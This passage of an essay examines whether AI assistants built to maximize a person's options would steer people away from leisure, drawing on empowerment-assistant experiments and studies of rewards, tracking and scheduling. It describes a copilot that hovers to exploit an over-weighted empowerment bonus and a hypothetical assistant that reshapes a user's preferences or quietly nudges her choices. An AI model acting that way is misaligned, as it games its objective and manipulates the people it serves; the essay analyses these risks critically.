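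Suppose the model covers two evenings of three hours each, and the goals are "Ana has played for at least one hour," "at least two hours," and so on up to six. If she plays for all of the first evening, she attains three of these goals and can still attain the other three the next evening. If we ignore discounting, all six count in full, so her goal-attainment power is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If she does nothing that evening, she can attain only the first three goals, and her power is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Playing in the quartet now scores one bit higher than waiting, and playing longer scores higher than playing for less time.

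This is the most successful defense, but the result depends on which other goals are on the list. A designer who doesn't want to judge between Ana's possible goals should also include "Ana has waited for at least one hour" and so on up to six. After an evening of playing, she has attained or can attain six of the playing goals and three of the waiting goals, and after an evening of waiting, the numbers are reversed. The two evenings therefore tie again, at log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

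| Goals on the list | After playing | After waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of playing only | 2.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Hours of playing and hours of waiting | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

The quartet had an advantage only because the designer chose to list playing and leave out waiting. That may be an excellent choice, but it gives up the neutrality between goals that made option counting attractive. A metric with such a list registers leisure, but it no longer scores evenings just by how many outcomes they leave her, so the second step isn't true of it. If the designer keeps the list neutral, the second and third steps still apply.

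### From leaving leisure out to crowding it out

None of the five objections refutes the weak claim, provided the metric stays neutral about what people do. But an omission alone can't establish the strong claim, that an assistant maximizing the metric would steer people away from leisure, because maximizing a metric doesn't necessarily reduce what it omits.

Leaving something out of a score becomes dangerous when someone maximizes the score. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that a system that optimizes some variables will often push the ones missing from its objective to extreme values. In the earlier table, the course left Ana with 0.32 bits more than the quartet did. An assistant that maximized only the option count would recommend the course even if the difference were 0.01 bits and the quartet were the best evening of her year, because the count leaves out how good the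 evening is.

Unlike the weak claim, the strong claim still requires that, at some point, another hour of leisure leaves Ana with fewer options.

Cannell gives a reason to doubt that it would, at least with a very capable assistant. Asked whether an AI that maximized his empowerment would want to make him less interested in games and other fun, he answered "yes and no." It would probably be easier for the AI to do the hard work itself than to turn people into harder workers. If an assistant could earn money for Ana and handle her paperwork faster than she could, her free evenings would add little to her options however she used them, so it could leave her to her music. This seems right for money and paperwork, but it is less convincing for skills, fitness and reputation, which Ana can build only by spending her own time on them, at least with current technology.

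She might also ignore the advice. An assistant meant to get her to take the course would then do better if she came to prefer it. A critic told Cannell that an AI meant only to make him powerful would have reason to persuade him to want power for its own sake, since he might otherwise use it up. Cannell denied that such an AI would have any reason to change a person's long-term goals, but he allowed that it might have an incentive to make the person as patient as itself. If the assistant succeeded in doing this to Ana, she would go to the course willingly every Tuesday, and an observer would see no conflict between its recommendations and her wishes.

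## How an option-maximizing assistant would treat rest, hobbies and play

Researchers have built several assistants that try to raise a person's empowerment. The assistants' behavior gives some idea of how one would treat Ana's evenings, but the evidence is indirect because none of the studies examined leisure. Du and colleagues and Myers and colleagues used video games, but only to test control and cooperation, and a more recent study used programming problems.

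### The copilot that hovered

In the simulated moon landing by Du and colleagues, a player and an AI copilot steer the same craft, but only the player can see the landing site. The copilot has to work from the craft's position and motion and from the player's last 20 inputs. Its reward during training has two parts:

copilot's reward = reward from the game + c × the player's empowerment

The game rewards a landing at the right site and penalizes a crash. To estimate empowerment quickly, Du and colleagues simulated ten random flights from the craft's current position and measured how widely the end points were spread. They tested values of c, the weight given to empowerment, from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and got the best results at 0.001. With that weight, 20 human players landed successfully 33 percent of the time on average, compared with 17 percent when the copilot was trained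 without empowerment.

The hovering began when c was too high. Nobody programmed the copilot to prevent landings, but the game pays for a landing only once, while the empowerment bonus builds up at every step the craft stays in the air. Suppose a landing earns 100 points and ends the game, and a hovering craft has an empowerment of 5 at each of 1,000 steps. With c at 0.001, hovering to the end earns 0.001 × 5 × 1,000 = 5 points, so landing is better. With c at 1, hovering earns 5,000 points. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out discounting and the penalty for running out of time.)

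Players' comments suggested that, even at the best weight, the copilot steadied the craft but left them with less control over left and right movement. Most players made good use of this tradeoff, and they agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier, at 6.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.55 for the other. The survey didn't measure whether the game was more fun, and a striving player might have preferred a craft that was harder to land.

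Ana's quartet isn't much like a landing, because on Wednesday she can still do everything she could do before. The experiment better matches decisions that use up options, such as spending her savings on a year of travel.

### Good for most goals, bad for one

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues warned about decisions that reduce a person's options, using the example of a family that has fewer choices of vacation after having a child. Their mathematics helps explain how an assistant could be useful in general and still get in this family's way. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a person's empowerment puts a lower bound on the reward she can expect, averaged over many possible goals. One assumption is that these goals are spread evenly over all states of the world.

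An average like this can rise while one goal gets harder to reach. If an assistant made nine possible goals 10 percentage points more likely to succeed and a tenth 50 points less likely, the average chance of success would go up by 4 points, but a family that cared about the tenth goal would be much worse off.

Myers and colleagues also changed the definition of empowerment. Their version, effective empowerment, depends on what a person tends to do rather than on everything she could do. In the cooking game Overcooked, their assistant learned to wait until its partner put an onion in a pot, then add another to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. An assistant that followed Ana's lead like this might be good company for a hobby.

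But if Ana plays in the quartet every Tuesday, her choice carries 0 bits, like that of someone who always switches a lamp on. If she tossed a coin each week to choose between the quartet and a class, and the two left her in different situations, her choice would carry 1 bit. An assistant that maximized this measure would therefore have a slight reason to disrupt her habit. This follows from the formula, but Myers and colleagues did not test anything like it.

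### Doing the predictable parts

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies effective empowerment to a language model that suggests code. Its method, Empower, is based on the idea that programmers have little influence over a program while typing predictable lines, so the assistant should write those lines and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

Ellis and colleagues took existing programs, cut each one off at a random point and had a language model estimate how likely the text that followed was. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose estimated probability stayed above a fixed limit. In the version they tested with people, the limit was 2⁻⁴, or one in sixteen.

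In a double-blind study, 18 people each spent 25 minutes on a programming problem alone and then 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants. Fourteen (78 percent) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more in practice. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that majority was not statistically significant.

The other assistant was a model without this training and with a length limit on its suggestions. It still made about 333 suggestions per person, compared with 208 from Empower, and they were nearly twice as long. Participants may have preferred Empower only because it interrupted them less. Empower also relies on what Ellis and colleagues call a rough approximation, and it looks only one step ahead. The study is therefore good evidence for a coding assistant that stops at the right point, but weak evidence for maximizing people's options in general.

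A lay summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* suggests that people like an assistant that does the "easy tasks" and leaves them the interesting work. This makes sense for programming, but in many hobbies the predictable parts are most of the activity. Once a knitter has chosen her pattern, nearly every stitch is predictable, so an assistant that applied the same rule would do almost all the knitting and leave her to pick the wool.

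Ellis and colleagues expect later assistants to take predictable actions on a person's behalf in other areas, such as using an app. They don't propose this for hobbies, but an assistant that acted this way would need something other than predictability to tell chores from pastimes, since knitting is as predictable as washing dishes.

### Planning Ana's week

No experiment has put an option-maximizing assistant in charge of Ana's calendar, so its behavior here is inferred from the formulas. Suppose it plans her seven evenings to maximize her goal-attainment power by the end of the week. She starts tired, with eight goals and a 90 percent chance of success at each. One early night raises each chance to 95 percent, a second raises it to 100 percent, and a third does nothing. A Spanish class meets on Tuesday and Thursday, and each session adds one goal she is sure to reach once she is rested.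 A climbing club on Saturday adds another, because she meets people there who could help her. The quartet and blank waiting add nothing.

With ζ at 2 and no discounting, the scores are:

| Evenings planned so far | Goals | Chance of success at each | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 90% | 2.70 |
| One early night | 8 | 95% | 2.85 |
| Two early nights | 8 | 100% | 3.00 |
| Two early nights, two classes | 10 | 100% | 3.32 |
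| Two early nights, two classes, climbing club | 11 | 100% | 3.46 |

This takes up five evenings. The assistant has no basis for choosing how to spend the other two, because a third early night, the quartet and an evening of doing nothing all leave the score at 3.46 bits.

The assistant would protect Ana's sleep up to the point where more of it stops restoring her. *Ethically Aligned Opportunistic Scheduling for Productive Laziness* (2019) describes a scheduler that treats rest in a similar way. It uses workers' moods, workloads and backlogs to schedule rest when it will help the whole group get more done. In Pieper's terms, these breaks would still be part of work, even if the workers were grateful for them.

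The assistant leaves the quartet whatever evenings remain. It has no objection if Ana's friends can play on Friday. But if they can play only on Tuesday, she would have to miss a Spanish class, which would lower her score by log₂ 11 − log₂ 10, or 0.14 bits, so the assistant would choose Spanish. The more useful activities there are competing for the same hours, the more music it crowds out, and in a city with a worthwhile class every night, the quartet might have no evenings left.

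An assistant that maximizes less strictly, such as the robot that Heitzig and Potham propose, would have a weaker bias. If the probability of each suggestion were proportional to 2 raised to its power score, the assistant would suggest Spanish on Tuesday 11 times for every 10 times it suggested the quartet. This difference would hardly matter to Ana in one week, but it would grow if the designer made the assistant more sensitive to the score.

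An option-maximizing assistant would apply the same reasoning to Ana's choice of hobbies. An orchestra with sixty members offers more new contacts than three old friends, and a piece she has never played may teach her more than one she has loved for years. An informal session she can skip leaves her more choices than a promise to come every week. The assistant would therefore tend to favor the orchestra, the new piece and the informal session, even if Ana enjoyed them less.

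A critic of Cannell's argument gave the example of tourists on a submarine trip, who can do little else while they are underwater. Cannell replied that they are converting money into other kinds of empowerment, since they learn something and come home with a good story. An assistant that accepted this reasoning would book the trip, but it would value it for the story and the knowledge, and would see less point in it for someone who just wanted to look at the fish.

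### Suggesting is easier than forbidding

An option-maximizing assistant would rarely have a reason to stop people from having hobbies, because a hobby is one of the things a person could do, and forbidding it removes an option. If Ana plays the viola and "Ana has played with her friends" is one of her eleven goals, locking up the viola would reduce her measured options by 0.14 bits, the same as losing a Spanish class. Even if the count missed this loss, the assistant would gain nothing by locking up the viola.

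The exceptions are choices that close off many others, as landing did for the copilot. Ana might want to sell her car to buy a better viola, or take an unpaid year off to play. An assistant that controlled her bank account and gave options too much weight might well get in the way.

Day to day, the bias would show in what the assistant suggests, prepares and makes easy. It might reserve Ana's place in the Spanish class, download the lesson and plan her route. It would have no reason to do as much for the quartet, because an evening of playing adds nothing to its option count. By evening, Ana could go to the class with one tap, but to play she would have to message three people and find the music. She would still have both options, so counting them would not reveal the bias.

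An AI system's suggestions can influence what people do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom, in which participants discussed their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Afterwards, 75 percent reported following its advice, although this didn't improve their well-being. The trial wasn't about hobbies, and people don't always report their own behavior accurately. But if people follow advice this readily, an assistant that slightly favors courses could change how users spend many evenings without refusing any requests.

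The same assistant could also give Ana more leisure by taking over chores such as tax forms and grocery orders. If it saved her five hours a week and she spent two more hours on Spanish because of its suggestions, she would have three more hours for music than she had without it. So an assistant can advise people against leisure and still leave them with more of it, as long as it saves more time than its suggestions take up.

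### What current assistants advise

Developers train general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT largely to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly, not to maximize people's options. If these assistants favor productive uses of time, the preference must have another source, perhaps the texts they learned from or the answers that people rewarded.

An example in *PRISM* (2025) looks like such a preference. A worker who has been missing deadlines tells GPT-4o that a manager suggested productivity apps, and asks which ones to try. The model lists six, including Todoist and Trello. *PRISM* objects that missed deadlines often have emotional causes that an app won't fix, and that narrow answers can add up over many conversations. But the worker did ask for apps, and a single conversation can't show how often a model gives advice like this.

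Advice about money is a close comparison, because savings give people options later. According to MIT Sloan, language models advised people who had lost a job to cut their spending too sharply, even when they had savings to live on. The models tended to apply simple rules of thumb, and more detailed prompts improved their advice. If their advice about time were equally cautious, they would tell people to give up too many pleasant evenings. But good rules for saving money are not necessarily good rules for spending an evening, so this result is at most a reason to test what models advise about leisure.

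Another result seems to point the other way. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten language models, in twelve languages, whether they agreed with various claims about work. All ten leaned toward the view that a four-day week benefits organizations more than a five-day one. On a scale from −2 to 2, where negative numbers favor four days, scores ranged from −0.11 for Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Flash to −0.91 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. But a model could agree because it associates an extra day off with better work on the other four, which would make the day off a kind of rest.

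Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, gave four models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. One question was whether work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. They compared the models' answers with men's and women's, and found that all four models were slightly closer to women. They didn't investigate whether the models put work before leisure.

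*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to the conversations Ana might have. It randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to an AI that flattered them, one that challenged them, a neutral one or no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, including doubtful choices such as neglecting sleep. The experiment tested the effects of an assistant that agrees too readily, which might approve of Ana staying up late whether she was working or playing cards.

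None of these studies tested whether an assistant favors a productive evening over one that a person would simply enjoy.

### How to test for a productivity bias

Guey and colleagues' method could be adapted to test whether a model favors study over play. Researchers would ask the model whether it agrees that a free evening is better spent on a course than on playing music with friends. They would then swap the course and the music and ask again. Agreement would score 1 and disagreement −1, with strong answers counting double. The researchers would reverse the sign of the second score and average the two.

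A model that agrees with the first claim and disagrees with the second gets (1 + 1)/2 = 1, a lean toward the course. One that agrees with both gets (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The second claim is needed because a model may agree with any claim it is given. Meta's LLaMA 4 Maverick, for instance, tended to agree both that a five-day week is better for organizations and that a four-day week is.

A model's general opinions about leisure may not predict its advice, so researchers should also ask it for help with realistic plans. A user might say that she has a free Saturday and likes both Spanish and chamber music. The researchers would count the hours the model gives to learning, chores, rest and activities done for their own sake, then change one fact at a time. If the user says she is fully rested, a sensible model would suggest less sleep but have no reason to suggest less music. If she adds that her choice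 won't affect her skills, friendships or energy, the model should no longer favor Spanish. A model that still did would be treating productive activities as better even when they bring none of these benefits.

The reason for a recommendation also matters. An assistant could recommend a long walk because Ana enjoys walking or because it will help her concentrate on Monday. It could suggest plenty of leisure and still justify every hour as preparation for work. If the assistant can also edit a calendar, researchers should record which activities it books and sends reminders about, since a person may never see the options it didn't prepare.

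Deciding how much of a preference is too much would be harder. Guey and colleagues call a preference a bias only if it can be judged against an outside standard, such as equal-employment law for gender and age. No law governs how Ana should divide her week, and an even split between Spanish and music would be arbitrary. Some people who ask for advice would also do better to take the course.

People's own later judgments would be a better standard for whether an assistant has a productivity bias. Researchers could recruit people who are undecided between a course and a hobby, and record which one the assistant would recommend for each person without telling them. They would then randomly assign each person to one or the other, ask how the evening was, and ask again a few months later whether it was time well spent. If the assistant kept recommending the course for the kinds of people who were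 more satisfied with the hobby both times, it would have a productivity bias by the standards of the people it was advising.

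## What scoring and scheduling do to leisure

An assistant that values leisure only for its later benefits could still recommend plenty of it. It might tell Ana to play quartets because music will leave her fresher for work, put the rehearsal in her calendar and count her hours. Pieper would expect this to fail, since he thought people who seek leisure only to recover for work don't find it. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea by promising people rewards, counting what they do, scheduling their leisure and telling them it is useful or wasteful.

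### Paying children to draw

In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett described an experiment with 51 nursery school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip markers. Some agreed to draw in return for a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others drew without expecting anything and received the certificate as a surprise, and the rest drew and received nothing. When the markers were available again during free play a week or two later, children who had drawn for the promised certificate spent about 9 percent of their time drawing, compared with 17 percent for those who had received nothing and 18 percent for those who had received a surprise.

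The promise of the certificate, rather than the certificate itself, seems to have done the harm, since the children who got it as a surprise went on drawing. Psychologists call this overjustification. A child who draws to get a certificate may conclude that the certificate is why she draws.

*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. Its main measure was how much people chose to do an activity when they were free to do something else. Rewards for taking part lowered this free choice by 0.40 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people within a group differ), rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means that about 66 percent of unrewarded people scored above the average rewarded person, compared with 50 percent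 if there were no effect. The effects on people's reported interest in the activity were less than half as large. Positive feedback increased interest.

Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded from a 1994 meta-analysis that the harm was limited and easy to prevent. They defended this view with Katherine Banko in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001). The paper found that rewards increased people's interest in dull tasks and did no harm when they depended closely on how well people performed. But it also found harm when the task was interesting and people expected a tangible reward that had little to do with their performance. Those conditions applied in the nursery school experiment, and they would also apply if an assistant gave Ana points toward a gift card for every evening of music, so the two sides would probably agree that this was a bad idea. It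 would be safer for an assistant to tell her she had played the slow movement better than last week.

### Counting steps and pages

Phones can count people's steps even when they walk for pleasure. Etkin (2016), in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, tested whether such counting can reduce enjoyment, as rewards can. In one experiment, 105 students spent ten minutes coloring simple shapes, such as a fish. Some saw a running count of the shapes they had finished. This group colored 8.7 shapes on average, compared with 6.9 for the others, but enjoyed it less. They also used fewer colors, and independent judges found their pictures less creative.

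Etkin then ran five experiments on walking and reading. In each, people who could see a count rated their enjoyment lower on a seven-point scale:

| Activity | Participants | Enjoyment without a count | Enjoyment with a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring | 105 students | 5.13 | 4.63 |
| Walking, pedometer optional | 91 students | 5.33 | 4.82 |
| Walking, pedometer required | 100 students | 5.21 | 4.47 |
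| Reading in a lab | some of 310 students | 5.97 | 5.19 |
| Reading online | 236 adults | 5.64 | 5.27 |
| Reading, looking at the count optional | 66 students | 5.37 | 4.68 |

The differences were all in the same direction, although those for coloring and online reading narrowly missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Distraction doesn't explain them well, because in a follow-up with 160 people, those without a counter saw a letter that changed after each shape and still enjoyed coloring more than those who saw a number. People who had seen a count were also more likely to say that walking or reading felt like work.

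The step counts look odd. Etkin analyzed them as logarithms, and converting the averages from the first walking experiment back to steps gives a typical count of about 2,900 for students who could read their pedometers and 1,100 for those whose pedometers she had taped shut. Few people would walk more than twice as far just because they could check a counter, so something else may have affected the counts.

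Etkin also looked at what happened after the count disappeared. The 236 adults read for eight minutes, then for two more without page numbers. In those two minutes, people who had seen page numbers earlier read 3.75 pages, compared with 4.20 for the others. Among the 66 students, 9 of the 33 who could check a page count wanted to keep reading, compared with 16 of the 33 who couldn't. Etkin reports this difference as statistically significant, but a standard test gives about an 8 percent probability of a gap this large by chance alone, above the usual 5 percent cutoff.

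People don't seem to expect counting to make an activity less enjoyable. When Etkin asked another 104 participants, 88 percent wanted their steps counted, and on average they predicted that it would make walking more enjoyable. Pettinico and Milne's *Living by the numbers* (2017) is more favorable to tracking. They found that it motivates people in several areas of life, and they encourage companies to build it into products meant to change behavior. Their result is compatible with Etkin's, because her participants usually did more when they could see a count. Tracking could therefore be good for someone who wants to walk more for her health, even if it is bad for someone who just likes walking.

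### Fun at a fixed time

An assistant that manages a calendar could also affect leisure by giving it a time slot. *The Calendar Mindset* (Tonietto and Malkoc, 2016) reports 13 studies of scheduled leisure, most of them about imagined plans. In one, 163 students imagined going for frozen yogurt with a friend. Some had agreed the day before to meet at four o'clock, some had agreed to go sometime in a gap of a few hours, and some ran into the friend and went immediately. Those with a fixed time looked forward to it least, scoring 4.92 on average, compared with 5.28 for a rough plan and 5.42 for no plan. The difference between the last two is small enough to be chance, so the problem seems to come from fixing the time, not from planning ahead.

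When 228 people imagined either test-driving a car for fun or taking one to the car wash, a chore, they looked forward to the test drive less if it was scheduled for a fixed time. Scheduling made no difference to how much they looked forward to the car wash.

Tonietto and Malkoc also tested real activities. They asked 160 people to choose a funny video and either watch it immediately or pick a time to watch it in the next couple of days. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as employment, those who picked a time enjoyed their video slightly less (5.43 versus 5.83 on a seven-point scale). However, 14 of the 97 people asked to pick a time never finished the study.

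In the most realistic experiment, Tonietto and Malkoc gave 148 students tickets for free coffee and a cookie on campus during final exams. Some had to choose an exact time for their break, and others could come at any point in a two-hour window. On a nine-point scale, students with an exact time rated the break 6.48, and those with a window rated it 7.57. But 49 percent of the students with an exact time came, compared with 26 percent of those with a window.

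The difference in turnout makes the enjoyment scores hard to interpret. An exact time may have brought in students who didn't much want a break and would otherwise have forgotten about it. Suppose the keenest 26 percent would have come and rated the break 7.57 with or without an exact time. The difference in scores would then appear if the other students who came at an exact time rated it about 5.3 on average, even if scheduling reduced nobody's enjoyment. Tonietto and Malkoc saw no reason to think the two groups of visitors differed, and found that they had been studying for about equally long, but didn't measure how much each student had wanted a break beforehand.

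Even if the loss of enjoyment is real, the turnout gives Ana a reason to accept it. Four busy people who agree to play "sometime next week" may never play at all. As a compromise, they could keep Tuesday evening free and start once everyone has arrived and eaten. Grabmeier reports in *3 research-based ways to maximize the fun of leisure activities* that Malkoc and Tonietto later recommended rougher scheduling, not an end to planning. In their 2016 article, they also suggest that a fixed time may not bother people who care a great deal about an activity, such as a football fan waiting for the Super Bowl, and Ana may care that much about Tuesdays.

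Independent replications of the tracking and scheduling experiments are hard to find, so both findings are less secure than the finding about rewards, which many research groups have tested.

### Telling people that leisure is useful

An assistant could avoid points, counters and exact times and still tell Ana that music is good for her. Etkin's experiment with 310 students comes closest to testing this. Before they read a book excerpt for eight minutes, some students saw a note calling reading useful and educational, others saw one calling it fun and relaxing, and the rest saw neither. Their average enjoyment was:

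| Note about reading | No page count | Page count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.97 | 5.19 |
| Fun and relaxing | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Useful and educational | 5.18 | 5.57 |

Among students who saw no page count, those who had read a single sentence about the later benefits of reading enjoyed it less than the others. This supports Pieper, because the sentence reduced enjoyment about as much as counting pages did. Counting did not further reduce enjoyment among students who already thought of reading as useful. Etkin also cites an experiment in which people became less interested in yoga after thinking about its benefits, such as better balance.

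In *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment*, Tonietto, Malkoc and colleagues (2021) asked 302 people how much they had enjoyed Halloween. Among people who had done something mainly for pleasure, such as going to a party, those who considered leisure wasteful had enjoyed it less. There was no clear relationship among people who had taken children trick-or-treating or handed out candy, which can feel more like duties.

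In a survey of 199 students, those who considered leisure wasteful reported more depression, anxiety and stress. The correlation with depression was 0.33 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The survey doesn't show which causes which, since someone who is depressed may stop seeing the point of going out.

To test whether beliefs about leisure affect how much people enjoy it, Tonietto and colleagues had 458 students read one of four invented newspaper articles and then watch a video of funny cats. Students who read that leisure was wasteful rated their enjoyment 55 out of 100, and those who read that it was unproductive rated it 54. Those who read that leisure was productive, because it reduces stress and increases energy, rated it 63. Students who read about coffee makers rated it 64, so describing leisure as productive did not increase enjoyment. The researchers found the same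 pattern when 189 students played Tetris.

The article about productive leisure may have failed because most of the students didn't object to leisure. The experiment didn't select people who thought leisure wasteful, so it can't show whether the article would have helped them. In Ohio State News' *Think leisure is a waste*, Rebecca Reczek, one of the researchers, says that giving leisure a productive goal helps people who think it wasteful get some of its benefits. Her claim goes beyond the experiments, and the best evidence for it is the Halloween survey, which compared people doing different things.

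Tonietto and colleagues also tested a more favorable article, which called leisure wasteful but argued that this made it beneficial. Among 351 students, those who read it enjoyed the cat video less than those who read about coffee makers (59 compared with 67). An assistant that told Ana to waste some time because it would do her good might therefore make her evening slightly less enjoyable. Reynolds, writing for the British Psychological Society, suggested in response to the research that interventions should focus more on enjoyment, since leisure ought to be a break from goals and productivity.

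These experiments changed what people saw or believed while they were reading, walking or watching cats, so they don't show that leisure suffers when someone else chooses it for its benefits. An assistant could calculate that the quartet will help Ana recover, but tell her only that her friends are free on Tuesday. A calculation she never thinks about wouldn't make her evening worse, just as it was no worse when her employer gave her Tuesdays off to reduce mistakes. But if Ana asks why the assistant suggested the quartet, an honest answer would mention recovery. The assistant could more easily give her a good answer if it also had another reason to suggest music.

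### Too little and too much free time

*Having Too Little or Too Much Time* (Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield, 2021) suggests that an assistant would be wrong to give Ana as much free time as possible, even if leisure is valuable. It analyzes two surveys covering 35,375 Americans, in which people with very little free time reported lower well-being, as did people with a great deal of it. According to Well+Good's *Is There a 'Free-Time Sweet Spot'?*, Cassie Mogilner Holmes, one of the researchers, says that more free time goes with greater happiness for people who have less than two hours a day, but not for people who have more than five.

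Surveys like these can't establish that free time itself makes people unhappy, because someone with eight free hours a day may have lost a job or be too ill to work. Sharif and colleagues therefore added two online experiments with more than 6,000 people in total. In one, participants imagined having 15 minutes, three and a half hours or seven hours of free time every day for at least six months. Those who imagined three and a half hours expected the highest well-being. Participants with 15 minutes expected more stress, and those with seven hours expected to feel less productive.

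In the other experiment, participants imagined having either three and a half or seven free hours a day and spending them productively or unproductively. They expected lower well-being with seven hours than with three and a half only when they imagined spending the time unproductively. But these were only predictions, and Etkin's participants were wrong about even the effect of a pedometer. Some people might also expect long free days to be bad because they have learned to think of unproductive time as wasteful.

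Sharif and colleagues used "productive" for activities such as hobbies and exercise, and "unproductive" for activities such as watching television or using a computer. An afternoon of quartets would count as productive even if Ana gained no new skills or contacts from it. The results therefore don't show that people with long free days need more work or more courses. They fit Aristotle's view that having time is different from knowing how to use it. Holmes says that long hours of free time become a problem when people don't spend them in ways they find worthwhile.

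These findings still count against any assistant that treats more free time as always better. UCLA Anderson Review quotes the researchers' warning to overworked people not to give up all their obligations, because having entire days free could leave them just as unhappy. An option count would not capture this if it listed enough things Ana could do with her time, because every extra free hour would then raise her score.

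### When the score becomes the goal

Rewards and counters can make people enjoy an activity less, but Nguyen is concerned that a number can change what they want from it. Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes people who adopt a simple aim and keep it, unlike a striving player, who drops the aim of winning when the game is over.

In value capture, a person starts with rich and subtle values, or with values she is still working out. She enters a setting that offers her a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to base her decisions on that version instead. Someone might buy a fitness tracker to become healthier and end up caring mainly about her step count, or go to university to learn and end up caring mainly about her grades.

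Value capture is different from responding to an incentive. A salesperson who chases a target only for the bonus still has her own values and will forget the target once the bonus is gone. If the target had captured her values, a month of low sales would feel like a bad month even if she had treated her customers well and her pay stayed the same.

Nguyen admits that simple values are clear and motivating, and that they make it easy to compare oneself with other people. But institutions usually design their numbers so that many people can collect and compare them, which means leaving out whatever varies from person to person. Ana plays for the sound of Haydn, for the company and for the pleasure of getting a difficult entry right. An app could easily record how many hours she plays. If she came to value that number instead, she might choose easy pieces that she can play for longer and skip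 the conversation afterwards.

Etkin's coloring experiment is the best support here for the idea that a number can change what people pursue. Students who saw a counter produced more shapes and put less into each one, so they gave up some of what the counter didn't record. But the experiment lasted ten minutes and doesn't show that the students came to care about the number of shapes. The reading experiments are also ambiguous. A reader who had come to care about her page count would have less reason to continue once it disappeared, but so would a reader who had started to find the book tedious.

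The other experiments offer less support for value capture. Lepper's children lost interest in drawing, but they showed no sign of becoming devoted to certificates. Setting a fixed time for frozen yogurt doesn't involve a score. The articles about wasteful leisure come closer, because they led students to enjoy a cat video less by suggesting a standard unrelated to the video. But that standard was a belief about productivity, not a number anyone was tracking. A proper test of value capture would have to last for months and ask people what they valued before they started tracking and after they stopped.

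In *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024) found that people prefer to track behavior they consider important. Their evidence came from surveys, experiments and website data, with 8,101 observations in total. If value capture is common, the activities people care about most may therefore be the most exposed to it.

They also can't rely on a loss of enjoyment to warn them. In another test with 300 people, Etkin gave half of them the goal of reading as many pages as possible. Counting pages reduced enjoyment for the readers without this goal. Those with the goal tended to enjoy reading more when they could see the count, though that result was not quite statistically significant. If Ana came to care about her hours of practice, she might enjoy watching them add up and not notice that she was playing less Haydn.

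## Objectives that could give activity its due

A designer could have the assistant reward Ana for every hour she plays, but the number of hours might then come to matter more than the music. Less crude changes to the assistant's objective, the quantity it tries to increase, include adding the value of the activity to the option count, using learned values for the near future, weighting possible goals by how likely Ana is to have them, requiring only a minimum number of options, and measuring directly how good her time is. Any replacement should at least be able to score the quartet above idle waiting when both leave Ana in the same position, which option counts can't do.

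### Adding the value of the evening

The simplest change is a weighted sum:

score = value of the activity + w × options left

The weight w sets how much one bit of options counts. Suppose Ana rates each evening from 0 to 10 for how worthwhile it is in itself, and no evening changes her options.

| Evening | Value | Options (bits) | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 5 | Score, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
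| Quartet | 8 | 3.00 | 11.0 | 23.0 | 38.0 |
| Course | 5 | 3.32 | 8.3 | 21.6 | 38.2 |
| Early night | 4 | 3.17 | 7.2 | 19.8 | 35.7 |
| Blank waiting | 2 | 3.00 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 32.0 |

The quartet beats blank waiting by 6 points whatever w is. Ana values the quartet 3 points more than the course, but the course leaves her 0.32 bits more, so the two tie when w is about 9.3. If w is higher, the assistant recommends the course.

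A designer can't work out what w should be from Ana's evening, because worth is measured in points and options are measured in bits. The right weight also depends on how often the assistant counts the options. If the course's advantage lasts a year and the assistant adds it to the score every week, it counts 52 times. The weight that produces a tie then falls to about 0.18, so an assistant with w set to 1 would recommend the course. The same repeated counting made the copilot in the moon landing hover.

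Du and colleagues already use a weighted sum, but the term besides empowerment covers general requirements, such as a robot's need to avoid collisions or the points a game awards, rather than the value of what the person is doing. They were also able to tune the weight by counting successful landings. Even then, the benefit varied between simulated pilots. Adding empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the landing rate from 8.5 to 30.7 percent for a pilot that chose the wrong action 30 percent of the time. A pilot that mostly repeated its last action did no better with empowerment (37.3 percent) than without it (38.4 percent).

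To tune w for Ana, a designer would need something like the count of landings, perhaps her judgment a few months later of which evenings were well spent. The weighted sum also needs a value for each activity but doesn't provide a way to find it.

### Learned values now, options later

Cannell suggests a division of labor in the discussion of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. The assistant would learn what people value in the near term and rely on empowerment for the long term. With H as the boundary between the two, this gives:

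score = learned value of the time before H + w × options after H

Near-term values should be easier to learn, because Ana can say tomorrow whether tonight was a good evening, but nobody can check today what she will want in twenty years. Cannell also argues that the values that differ most from empowerment are the most likely to change, so locking them in could be disastrous. If Ana loves Haydn now but comes to prefer gardening, an assistant that planned her old age around Haydn would have served her badly.

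A critic replied that these changeable values also decide what kind of future people get, so how they change matters a great deal. An assistant that judges the distant future by the options Ana has would be prepared for her to take up gardening. But it would rate the outcome just as highly if she lost interest in both music and gardening and cared only about having options.

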